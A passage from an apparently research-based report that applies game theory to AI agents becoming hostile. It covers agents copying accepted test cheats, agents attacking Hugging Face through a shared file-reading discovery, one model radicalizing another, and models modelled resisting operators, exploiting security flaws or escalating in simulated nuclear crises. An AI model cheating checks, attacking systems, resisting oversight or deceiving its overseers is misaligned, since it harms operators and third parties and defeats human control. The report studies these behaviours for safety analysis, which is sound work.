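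The effect largely faded outside the original conversation. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 percent of other agents. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models' parameters never changed, so these experiments show that agents' conduct changes with what they have just read, and give no evidence that agents acquire lasting new aims.

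### Imitation or shared news?

Vaid's results look like contagion, but an accepted cheat also gives other agents information. It shows them how to pass the test and suggests that the check will let the cheat through, which raises *s* in Graber's terms. An agent that cared only about its score could therefore cheat after reading it, even if it had no tendency to follow the group.

Expected reward cannot fully explain why agents copy cheating. Almost all agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted in the record, and 68 percent still copied it when an added line showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated. Seeing cheats rejected should have discouraged agents trying to get their work accepted. The agents may have been following the group,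 or reusing the only code they had seen pass the test.

Agents also seem to treat a system's acceptance of code as permission to cheat. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents on teams cheated when they saw an empty record and weren't told this. No teammate had cheated in either case, so imitation can't explain the difference.

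The timing of the Hugging Face attack favours shared news as the explanation. For more than a day, agents could see others attacking, but the share of attackers rose only after the file-reading discovery. Granovetter's model can also produce a pause, though, if nobody's threshold is low enough for the next step, and the discovery reached the agents together with messages from others that were already using it. Not all news had an effect, either, since the share stayed at about a fifth when one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on July 10.

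Imitation could also spread by changing how dangerous an attack seems. Agents that watch others attack for days without punishment may conclude that *h* is lower than they thought. With the illustrative numbers in the first row of the threshold table above, cutting *h* from 8 to 2 percent lowers the threshold from 80 to 50 percent, as much as the first discovery did. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm about the attack until July 19, so the agents had no reason to raise their estimates of *h*. Graber's model does not include this kind of learning.

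Graber suggests comparing agents that reached the board at the same time with equal time left, to see whether those that received assignments from a coordinator attacked sooner, but METR's published data doesn't include the assignments. An experiment like Vaid's could provide a cleaner test by giving some agents a discovery without any sign that others were using it, and showing other agents an attack in progress without telling them how it worked.

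The right response for an operator depends on whether agents are reacting to attackers they see or to shared news of discoveries. In Granovetter's group of 100, stopping the first attacker before anyone sees it prevents the other 99 attacks. If agents are reacting to shared news, stopping ordinary attackers does little, because the rest will join when they read about the next discovery. The operator would need to stop the few agents making discoveries or cut off the channel that carries them. Cutting the channel works in both cases, since it hides both the attackers and their methods.

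The number of attackers is a poor warning sign under either explanation. By the evening of July 10 it had held steady for more than a day, but twelve hours later about half of the agents on the board were attacking. An operator watching only that number might reasonably have expected it to stay steady that evening.

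## Can game theory describe an AI whose beliefs or aims are changing?

Most of the models so far give an AI fixed aims and attribute an attack to the AI's strength, its information or the behaviour of other agents. Researchers have recently tried to radicalize language models by having one model talk another into more extreme views. They recorded how the views changed but did not use game theory. Economists have several models of changing beliefs and tastes that might be used to describe such changes in an AI.

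### One model radicalizes another

Seckin and colleagues ran conversations between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One copy, the influencer, tried to make the beliefs of the other, the target, more extreme. The target played a persona based on one respondent's age, job, religion, politics and other answers in the 2024 US General Social Survey. The researchers built 3,309 of these personas.

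The influencer first chatted with the target until it had identified a belief that mattered to the target, such as "Spending time outdoors improves well-being". The target also picked the belief that appealed to it least from a list of ten, which included "Blue is a more calming color than green". The two then talked for 30 turns. In the *resonance* condition, the influencer reinforced the belief that mattered to the target. In the *persuasion* condition, it promoted the one the target had picked from the list. In control conversations, it discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

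Every five turns, the researchers questioned the target outside the conversation, so that its answers could not affect later turns. They asked how important the belief was, how warmly the target felt towards supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give to the belief. They also asked whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war.

Persuasion raised all six measures compared with the control. Support for violent protest at first fell under both persuasion and the control, and persuasion produced a small increase over the control only after about ten turns. Resonance had a larger effect on every measure. Most measures rose sharply early in these conversations, then levelled off or fell. Flattery, emotional support, unverified claims and other tactics all worked, but none was the most effective on every measure. Seckin and colleagues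 show the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

The researchers compared the two conditions by subtracting the rise over the control under persuasion from the rise over the control under resonance. The difference was positive from the start of the conversation, which they attribute to the target's existing attachment to the important belief. But that attachment would also raise the answers in the control conversations, so the subtraction should remove its effect. A quick effect in the first few turns would explain the difference better.

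The influence also spread to a related belief, which the target had said before the conversation followed from the important one. A target that cared about the outdoors, for example, might say that fresh air and hard work promote clarity. Answers about both beliefs rose, while answers about the unimportant belief stayed low. This counts against a general tendency to give higher numbers as a conversation goes on. It doesn't rule out simple agreeableness, since a model that agrees with praise for the outdoors would probably also agree with praise for fresh air.

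### How much do the answers show?

The influencer's instructions may have inflated some of the results. The influencer was told it would pay $10,000 a month for the belief, spend 80 hours a week on it, and rate supporters at 100 and opponents at 0. In control conversations, the figures were $0, 0 hours and 50 for both groups. If the influencer mentioned these figures, the target could copy them on three of the six measures. The questions about protest and war don't have this problem.

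The important and unimportant beliefs also differed in subject. The important ones concerned things like work, money and health, while the unimportant ones were matters of taste, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A target may be unwilling to go to war over a matter of taste because the subject is trivial, whether or not the belief is new to it.

The target was playing a person who could give money and risk their life, but a language model has no money or life. By the end of the conversations, the target pointed out that it was an AI in 6 to 8 percent of its answers under resonance. Dropping these answers did not change the overall pattern, but rewording the question about war changed the results. The experiment gave the target no chance to sabotage anything or spend real money. It shows that a small model's questionnaire answers can become more extreme, which is weak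 evidence that the model would do anything harmful.

Seckin and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-8B, another small model. There appears to be no direct replication on a stronger model, but there are related experiments. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after another model spent ten rounds trying to change their answers. They also gave the models tasks in which each choice of action implied a position. In a separate test, the models read long political texts. The table shows how often the models' answers and actions changed.

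| Model | View changed by persuasion | Action changed by persuasion | View changed by reading | Action changed by reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Under persuasion, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views, so a questionnaire could miss some of the most important changes. GPT-5's and Claude's stated views changed early in the conversation, while their actions kept changing as it went on. But the persuaders argued against the models' original positions. The results therefore show that argument can move stronger models, but provide little evidence about whether it makes them more extreme.

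Chen and colleagues put five agents with fixed extreme views in a population of 104. In a simulated election, average answers on seven-point scales moved towards the extremists' by 2.8 points with GPT-5.5 and 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shifts were measured from a survey taken before the agents had interacted, so some of the movement might have happened without any extremists. In a simulated financial crisis, the shift was about 2.8 points with either one extremist or ten, which suggests that talk of a crisis, rather than the extremists, may have caused most of the change.

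Their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had a better comparison, in which the same population played without extremists. With GPT-5.5, cooperation fell from 95 to 83 percent when extremists who always defected joined the game. Five defectors among the 104 agents would have lowered it only to about 91 percent if nobody else had reacted. The rest of the drop came from the other agents, who may simply have been retaliating.

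The values a model expresses can also stay fairly steady. In the simulated conversations of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), only 1.9 percent of the personas that GPT-4o played, and 6.4 percent of those that Gemma-4-E4B played, moved away from the values they first expressed.

### Turning persuasion into a game

Seckin and colleagues gave their influencer no reward for succeeding and no penalty for talking longer, and they stated no rule for how the target revised its views. Modeling this as a game would require payoffs for the influencer and either payoffs or such a rule for the target.

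For example, let *x* be the target's commitment to a cause, from 0 to 1, and suppose each turn of conversation closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The influencer gets 100*x* at the end and loses 2 for each turn. Another turn raises its final reward by 10(1 − *x*), so it keeps talking while *x* is below 0.8. It spends 14 turns on a target that starts at 0.2, and 7 turns on one that starts at 0.6. Both end up slightly above 0.8.

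This rule produces fast change early and little change later, as in most of Seckin and colleagues' measures. But it moves an indifferent target further in each turn than a sympathetic one, and Seckin and colleagues found the reverse. A rule that adds 0.1*x*(1 − *x*) each turn fits that finding better, because it adds 0.016 at a commitment of 0.2 and 0.024 at 0.6. Commitment can't fall under either rule, but some measures fell late in the conversations, so both rules would need changing to describe the whole path.

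### When an agent's acts confirm a wrong belief

An AI with a wrong picture of the world could also become more hostile by learning from experience, without an influencer. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2014) study players who consider only certain descriptions of how their actions lead to results, and may leave out the true one. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player does what is best given its belief, and it believes the description, among those it considers, that best fits the results of everyone's actions.

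The measure of fit is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If a result *y* has true probability *Q*(*y*) and the player's description gives it probability *R*(*y*), the divergence is the sum of *Q*(*y*) ln(*Q*(*y*)/*R*(*y*)) over all results. It is zero when the description is exactly right, and the player settles on the description with the smallest divergence.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Performance varies randomly, so the next performance is usually worse after a very good one and better after a very bad one. An instructor who does not allow for this will conclude that criticism improves performance and praise harms it.

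An AI could make a similar mistake about its operators. Suppose they limit its access in 10 percent of periods if it cooperates and in 80 percent if it resists them. The AI wrongly assumes that they do so equally often whatever it does. Its payoffs are:

| | Full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cooperates** | 10 | 0 |
| **AI resists** | 6 | 4 |

If the AI puts the chance of limits at *r*, it expects 10(1 − *r*) from cooperating and 6 − 2*r* from resisting, so it resists when *r* is above one half. The best-fitting *r* is the share of periods in which it has faced limits. An AI that always cooperates faces limits 10 percent of the time, so it keeps cooperating. An AI that always resists faces limits 80 percent of the time, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 4.4 from resisting. It keeps resisting, even though cooperating would earn it 9 on average.

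Both habits are Berk-Nash equilibria, and bad luck can move the AI from one to the other. Suppose the AI bases its estimate on its last ten periods, and a software fault limits its access in six of them. It starts to resist, and the operators' response then keeps its estimate high. This resembles radicalization through grievance, but the AI's aims never change, and its estimate matches its own experience.

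Separate estimates for cooperating and resisting would correct the mistake only if the AI tried both. If it never cooperates, it cannot learn how operators would respond to cooperation. Game theorists call the result a *self-confirming equilibrium*.

Learning does not always settle down, so Esponda and Pouzo, in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, define a concept that also covers cases where it doesn't. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is best under some belief that fits the results of actions in the set. The *Berk-Nash rationalizable* actions are those in the largest such set. Esponda and Pouzo show that, in their model of learning, any action that players keep returning to belongs to this set. The theory can therefore narrow down where learning leads, but not how long it takes to get there. Predicting the full path also requires a starting belief and a rule for updating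 it. Their later review, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), covers this kind of learning, in which the data depend on the agent's actions.

### Tests on six model families

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain why AI systems agree with users who are wrong. Their agent thinks that if users approve of agreement with probability *θ*, they must approve of correction with probability 1 − *θ*. The true approval rates, *a* for agreement and *c* for correction, need not add up to 1. If the agent agrees in a share *π* of cases, its best-fitting estimate is

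*θ* = *πa* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*),

and it agrees when this is above one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60 percent of the time and correction 80 percent of the time. An agent that always agrees estimates *θ* at 0.6 and infers that correction would win approval only 40 percent of the time, so it keeps agreeing and never discovers its mistake. An agent that always corrects estimates *θ* at 0.2 and keeps correcting. If the approval rates are instead 30 percent for agreement and 40 percent for correction, neither habit lasts, because the low approval for either behavior leads the agent to infer that the other would do better.

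To test these predictions, Xu and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, choose repeatedly whether to agree with a false statement or correct it. Each model saw its last ten choices and scores, and played 50 rounds at each of 100 combinations of approval rates. The models mostly corrected the user when only correction was rewarded. They often got stuck on one choice when both were rewarded, and switched most often when neither was.

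A much simpler agent, with no theory of users, would produce a similar pattern if it repeated a choice after a success and switched after a failure. If both choices succeed 30 percent of the time, it switches in 70 percent of rounds. If correction succeeds 80 percent of the time and agreement 20 percent, it corrects the user in 80 percent of rounds. A better test would be to ask the models what score they expected from the choice they had not made, because in Xu and colleagues' theory, approval for agreement lowers the expected score for correction.

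They also tested a case closer to hostile conduct, in which an agent can report a security flaw for a sure 10 points or exploit it. Exploiting it earns 100 points if the agent goes undetected and loses 100 if it is caught. If the risk of being caught is *θ*, exploiting the flaw earns 100 − 200*θ* points on average, so it is better than reporting if the risk is below 45 percent. The theory assumes the agent can imagine only a certain range of risks. The table shows what happens if the true risk is 70 percent.

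| Risks the agent can imagine | Its estimate after many attempts | Predicted conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 10% | Keeps exploiting the flaw |
| 10–60% | 60% | Stops, but may try again because honesty yields no evidence about the risk |
| 90–100% | 90% | Reports the flaw |

The models behaved much as the theory predicts. The optimists exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, and the pessimists almost never did, even at no risk. But Xu and colleagues created these agents by telling the models what to believe. The optimists were told that they put the risk below 10 percent and rarely changed this estimate, even after failures. The pessimists were also told to make safety their highest priority, which gave them an aim as well as a belief. The test shows that models can follow such instructions, but not that experience or training would make their beliefs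 this rigid.

Xu and colleagues propose building AIs that cannot imagine deception being safe enough to seem worthwhile. Such an AI would be worse at honest work that requires judging risk, such as testing a company's security. Expecting scrutiny can also backfire, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### When successful agents multiply

A population of AIs can become more hostile even if no individual AI learns anything. In *evolutionary game theory*, each agent has a fixed strategy, and strategies that score well become more common. Let *y* be the share of agents that sabotage others, *s* their average score, and *c* the average score of agents that cooperate. The *replicator equation* gives the rate at which the share changes:

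d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(*s* − *c*).

Suppose a company pairs agents at random to play a Stag Hunt and gradually replaces low scorers with copies of high scorers. Two cooperators score 3 each, and two saboteurs score 1 each. If a saboteur meets a cooperator, the saboteur scores 2 and the cooperator 0. Saboteurs then average 2 − *y* and cooperators 3(1 − *y*), so *s* − *c* is 2*y* − 1. Sabotage spreads if more than half the agents are saboteurs and dies out if fewer than half are.

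If saboteurs start at 51 percent of the population, their share reaches 55 percent after 3.2 units of time and 90 percent after 8.4. (One unit is the time in which a score advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of saboteurs to cooperators by about 2.7.) If they start at 49 percent, their share falls to 10 percent after 8.4 units. An operator who saw the slow early change might badly misjudge how the population would change later.

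The online essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* discusses when to expect players to play a Nash equilibrium in practice. One case is evolution, which can lead a population to either equilibrium of the Stag Hunt without any agent reasoning about the others.

The same equation can describe one learning agent, with *y* as the probability that it chooses sabotage. In 1997, the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple kind of reinforcement learning approximately follows the replicator equation if each reward changes behaviour only slightly. The equation fits language model training less well, because making one response more likely can change the probabilities of many others. It also cannot explain how sabotage begins, because if *y* starts at zero, it stays at zero.

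*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when wrong models of the world survive competition. In the earlier example, the AI stuck in resistance earns 4.4, while a better-informed AI would earn 9, so selection by payoff should remove the first. But a mistake can sometimes be an advantage. In a game of Chicken, a driver who wrongly expects to survive a crash will not swerve, so a rival who knows this will swerve.

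### When aims depend on the past

Economists usually treat tastes as fixed, but some models let them change by a stated rule. In a 1988 theory of addiction, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assumed that past use of a drug makes present use more rewarding. Suppose that sabotage similarly becomes more rewarding to an AI, starting at a value of 2 and rising by 0.5 after each success, while honest work is always worth 3 each period. If every attempt succeeds, an AI that looks only one period ahead never tries sabotage, but one that plans for ten periods begins immediately because it expects a total of 42.5 from sabotage and 30 from honest work.

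That calculation assumes the AI values future outcomes by the tastes it will have then. If it used its original tastes instead, ten acts of sabotage would be worth only 20, so it would avoid acquiring the new taste. An AI that judges by its current aims has a reason to resist both retraining and persuasion. Seckin and colleagues' target might have ended the conversation if it had reasoned this way.

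Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier's 2001 model of how parents pass on values comes closer to a game of persuasion. Parents choose how much effort to spend on teaching their children, and a child they fail to influence picks up values from someone at random. AI agents could pass on aims to new agents in a similar way, for instance if developers train the new ones on text that the old ones wrote. If a share *q* of agents is hostile, and hostile agents succeed in passing on their aims with probability *h* and friendly agents with probability *f*, the hostile share changes by *q*(1 − *q*)(*h* − *f*) each generation. If 10 percent of agents are hostile, and hostile agents succeed 50 percent of the time and friendly agents 10 percent, the hostile share rises to 13.6 percent in one generation.

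In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents in a minority try harder to pass on their values because their children are less likely to pick them up elsewhere. Different values can therefore persist in the same population. AI agents would behave like these parents only if they cared about what later agents wanted.

A theorist can also describe almost any change of aims as a fixed aim that depends on history, such as cooperating 100 times and then attacking. As with explanations of terrorism, such a description predicts nothing unless the theorist states the aim before the attack.

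### What data would the models need?

An analyst first has to find out whether an AI's aims have changed or it was hiding them. Young (2025) illustrates the problem in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* with two AI gardeners whose owners want natural gardens of native plants. Alpha has come to see beauty as tulips in perfect hexagons, and openly plants them. Beta understands what its owner wants but would rather grow grass, which takes less work, and plants native flowers only for inspections.

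Young distinguishes Alpha from Beta by how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its goal. Alpha's behaviour reveals about the same amount whether or not anyone is watching, while Beta's reveals much less when someone is. Comparing behaviour with and without apparent supervision could therefore tell them apart, provided the AI did not realise it was still being observed.

The models then need different measurements to predict a path:

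| Model | Path it can predict | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Game with an influencer | The target's commitment after each turn | Repeated measures of the target's conduct, and the influencer's gains and losses |
| Berk-Nash learning | Where conduct settles or cycles, and the steps on the way if the starting belief and learning rule are known | What the AI expects from each action, including those it avoids, and how people respond to each |
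| Replicator equation | The share of hostile agents over time | Scores for each pairing of strategies, and how quickly operators replace agents |
| Tastes that depend on past acts | The AI's payoffs after each act | Its choices between the same options at many dates |
| Passing on of values | The share of agents with each aim in each generation | How often new agents adopt the aims of older ones |

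The replicator equation is the easiest to get data for, because a developer can count agents and record their scores, but it describes a population. For a single AI, the influencer game may be the closest to being tested. Researchers could fit a rule to half of Seckin and colleagues' conversations and see whether it predicts the other half, then replace the questionnaire with choices that have consequences. Models of changing tastes are the hardest to test, because estimating an AI's payoffs even at one time requires its choices to be consistent with one another.

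## Do real AI systems behave as the models assume?

Game theory can predict a player's behavior only if the player's choices are consistent. To test whether language models' choices are, researchers have asked the models to rank outcomes, set them against each other in simulated crises, and threatened to replace them. The models often respond to incentives, but they also respond to the setting of a question and even the language it is written in, which should make no difference to a rational player with fixed payoffs.

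### What game theory takes for granted

Most of the games considered so far rely on some of five assumptions. The first four are that each player has stable and consistent preferences, looks ahead, acts as a single unit and has correct beliefs about the game. The fifth is that the players' payoffs and rationality are *common knowledge*, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

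| Assumption | Predictions that need it most | What survives without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Saklakov's attack thresholds, the bargaining range | Broad tendencies, if better options are still more likely |
| Foresight | Peace through repeated dealing, a well-timed attack, imitation of a friendly AI | Dominant strategies in a single round, the replicator equation |
| One unified player | Deals and trade between humans and an AI | Models of many agents, such as Granovetter's and Graber's |
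| Correct beliefs about the game | Security games, tests whose rules the AI knows | Predictions based on what the AI believes, as in Berk-Nash equilibrium |
| Common knowledge of payoffs and rationality | Mutual fear of a first strike, unravelling from a known last round | Dominant strategies, an AI's response to a fixed risk of shutdown |

Salib and Goldstein's prediction of war in a Prisoner's Dilemma is one of those that assume the least about how an AI reasons. Attacking is a dominant strategy, so the AI only has to compare its own payoffs. In a Stag Hunt, peace requires each side to expect restraint from the other, which is harder to justify if neither knows the other's payoffs. But uncertainty about the other side's payoffs can also help peace, as it does in Kreps and Wilson's games with a known last round.

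An AI without foresight would attack as soon as attacking looked better than cooperating for the next few minutes, probably while it was still weak. It would not behave well to earn trust or wait for the best moment to attack, so people would be more likely to get a warning.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options swapped and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did.

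A single score for each outcome predicted the larger models' choices well. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, but they were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues say this aversion to changed preferences does not show that current models resist such changes.

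Fitting scores to a fixed list of choices is easier than predicting new choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a sequence of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A consistent model should choose an outcome at least as often when it becomes more attractive, but on average this held for only 59.5 percent of the sequences. The best result was 80.1 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

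When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. Larger models were not always more consistent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models and raised the smallest one's from 25 to 58 percent. The test is strict because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, and most sequences rose overall. That overall trend may be enough to predict that a model will attack more often when an attack becomes more rewarding, but not to calculate the exact point at which it will start.

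Preferences are also less useful for predicting conduct if they don't motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured seven models' preferences among outcomes. A single score for each outcome predicted 94 percent of the models' choices in new pairs. The models then did essay and translation tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Yet judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake chose work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

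Telling the models to try hard produced the preferred version 77 percent of the time, so they could have done better work. They also did worse work when a win would fund something harmful. Consequences therefore made some difference, but the models' own rankings did not predict that difference. An analyst who used a questionnaire to estimate a model's payoffs for Saklakov's formula might be measuring something that has little effect on whether the model attacks.

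*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates language models' preferences from their choices with uncertain results and finds that these estimates describe the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences do.

### Are their failures systematic or erratic?

An AI that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often language models fail in this way. They divided a model's error into *bias*, the part that repeats across attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

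error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of squared error due to variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose a robot should stop at position 0. If it always stops at 4, its squared error is 16, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0 percent. If it stops at 4 half the time and at −4 the other half, its squared error is still 16, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 100 percent. If it alternates between 2 and 6, its average position is 4, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 4. Variance then accounts for 4 of the total 20, and its error-incoherence is 20 percent.

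Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was true even between long and short attempts at the same question. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every attempt.

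In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging many answers reduced the variance, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, game-theoretic models of patient deception and well-timed attacks describe an unusual kind of failure. But the measure is a share of total error, so an AI system can become more reliable overall while its remaining errors become more erratic. The tasks had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that bias would dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing.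 The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to protect their scores, which looks more like the case the researchers worry about.

Erratic behaviour can also be strategic. The hostile AI in Chen and colleagues' testing game behaves well only some of the time, so it would look inconsistent from one task to the next even though its aim stays the same.

### When better options are only more likely

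Game theorists can allow for mistakes with *quantal response*, in which a player chooses better options more often but not always. If two options are worth *a* and *b*, the player chooses the first with probability

*e*^(*λa*)/(*e*^(*λa*) + *e*^(*λb*)),

where *λ* measures the player's sensitivity to payoffs. With payoffs of 3 and 2 and a sensitivity of 1, the player chooses the better option 73 percent of the time. A sensitivity of 0 turns the choice into a coin toss, and a sensitivity of 3 raises the chance of the better choice to 95 percent.

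In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used this idea to define an equilibrium in which each player responds to the other's mistakes as well as its own payoffs. Allowing for mistakes changes some predictions more than others. In the version of the confrontation game where fighting is dominant, fighting is always worth 1 more to the AI than cooperating. An AI with a sensitivity of 1 therefore fights 73 percent of the time, rather than every time, whatever the human does.

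The peaceful equilibrium of the original game, a Stag Hunt, breaks down more easily. If the AI were certain that the human would trust it, it would cooperate 73 percent of the time. A human with the same sensitivity who expected this would trust the AI only 61 percent of the time. The AI would then cooperate 56 percent of the time, and the rates would keep falling toward 50 percent. At any sensitivity of 2 or less, both players choose at random in the only equilibrium. At a sensitivity of 3, a mostly peaceful equilibrium exists again, in which each side cooperates about 93 percent of the time.

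Even rare mistakes matter for an AI that makes many decisions. If an attack is worth 5 less to the AI than continuing to cooperate, an AI with a sensitivity of 1 still attacks in 0.67 percent of its decisions, or about 7 in every 1,000.

Quantal response assumes that a player's choices come from one ranking plus random noise. Under this assumption, a player that chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time must choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significant violations of this rule in every model and set of questions it tests, and concludes that no single ranking with independent noise can explain them. A model may instead have several rankings that conflict with each other.

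The formula also implies that adding a third option should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely have cyclical preferences but do break this rule. A sensitivity measured when an AI can only attack or comply may therefore give wrong predictions once the AI can also complain to its operators.

### High-stakes dilemmas

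*GT-HarmBench* tests whether language models behave differently in different kinds of game. It contains 1,535 scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. The basic version describes the consequences in words. In the main tests, the same model chose for both sides, with no communication between them. The table shows how often four of the 15 models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

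| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

On average, the models behaved partly as theory predicts. They showed more restraint in Chicken, where mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both sides, than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where aggression is a dominant strategy. Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to textbook play, usually defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperating in the Stag Hunt.

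Claude's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma looks irrational only if Claude cares solely about its own side's payoff. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, a player that gives the other side's payoff more than two-thirds the weight of its own always does best by cooperating. The payoffs an experimenter writes down may therefore differ from the ones a model acts on.

When the researchers added payoff numbers to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, models made the equilibrium choice 7.7 percentage points more often on average. When the researchers removed the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and left only the numbers, models made that choice 91 percent of the time. The models may have treated the numbers as an exercise with a known solution. Whatever the reason, experiments with abstract games probably overstate how selfishly a model will act in a realistic setting.

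The results also raise doubts about treating copies of one model as a single player. In Battle of the Sexes, both sides want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. A model playing both sides matched itself only 47 percent of the time. Models did well in simpler coordination games, but their success fell by 10.5 points when the researchers shuffled the order of the options. The copies had apparently been coordinating partly by picking whichever option came first. Copies that wanted to attack together would find it easier to coordinate if they could talk, as the agents on the July 2026 message board could.

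The researchers added possible remedies to the scenarios. Advice from a trusted mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts, which in theory should solve many of these problems, raised it by only 3. In Chicken, contracts increased mutual crashes from 6 to 38 percent, because models often went straight after reading that the other side would swerve. This is the best response to an opponent that swerves, but the models didn't account for the opponent doing the same. The remedies were only text in a prompt, and a model might respond differently to a contract that someone could enforce.

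### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues published wargames in which language models ran invented nations. Most models escalated, and a few arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that these escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

More recent games show clearer signs of strategy. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear power. In every turn, each leader forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline. The table leaves out the three games in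 which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. On Payne's scale, where the first use of tactical nuclear weapons scores 450 and all-out war 1,000, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign in the last turn. Theory predicts something like this, because a player about to lose risks little by gambling and an opponent can't retaliate after the final turn. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including threats to a regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

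GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice in Payne's simulation, but did not choose it either time. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and only that player knew this had happened. GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions, scoring 725 and 950, so correctly predicting its choices would not have been enough to predict the outcomes. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

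Claude often used its announcements as signalling models predict. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents fit the models less well. They had a record of Claude's earlier moves but did not adjust to the pattern, whereas a receiver using Bayes' rule would have started to discount its announcements.

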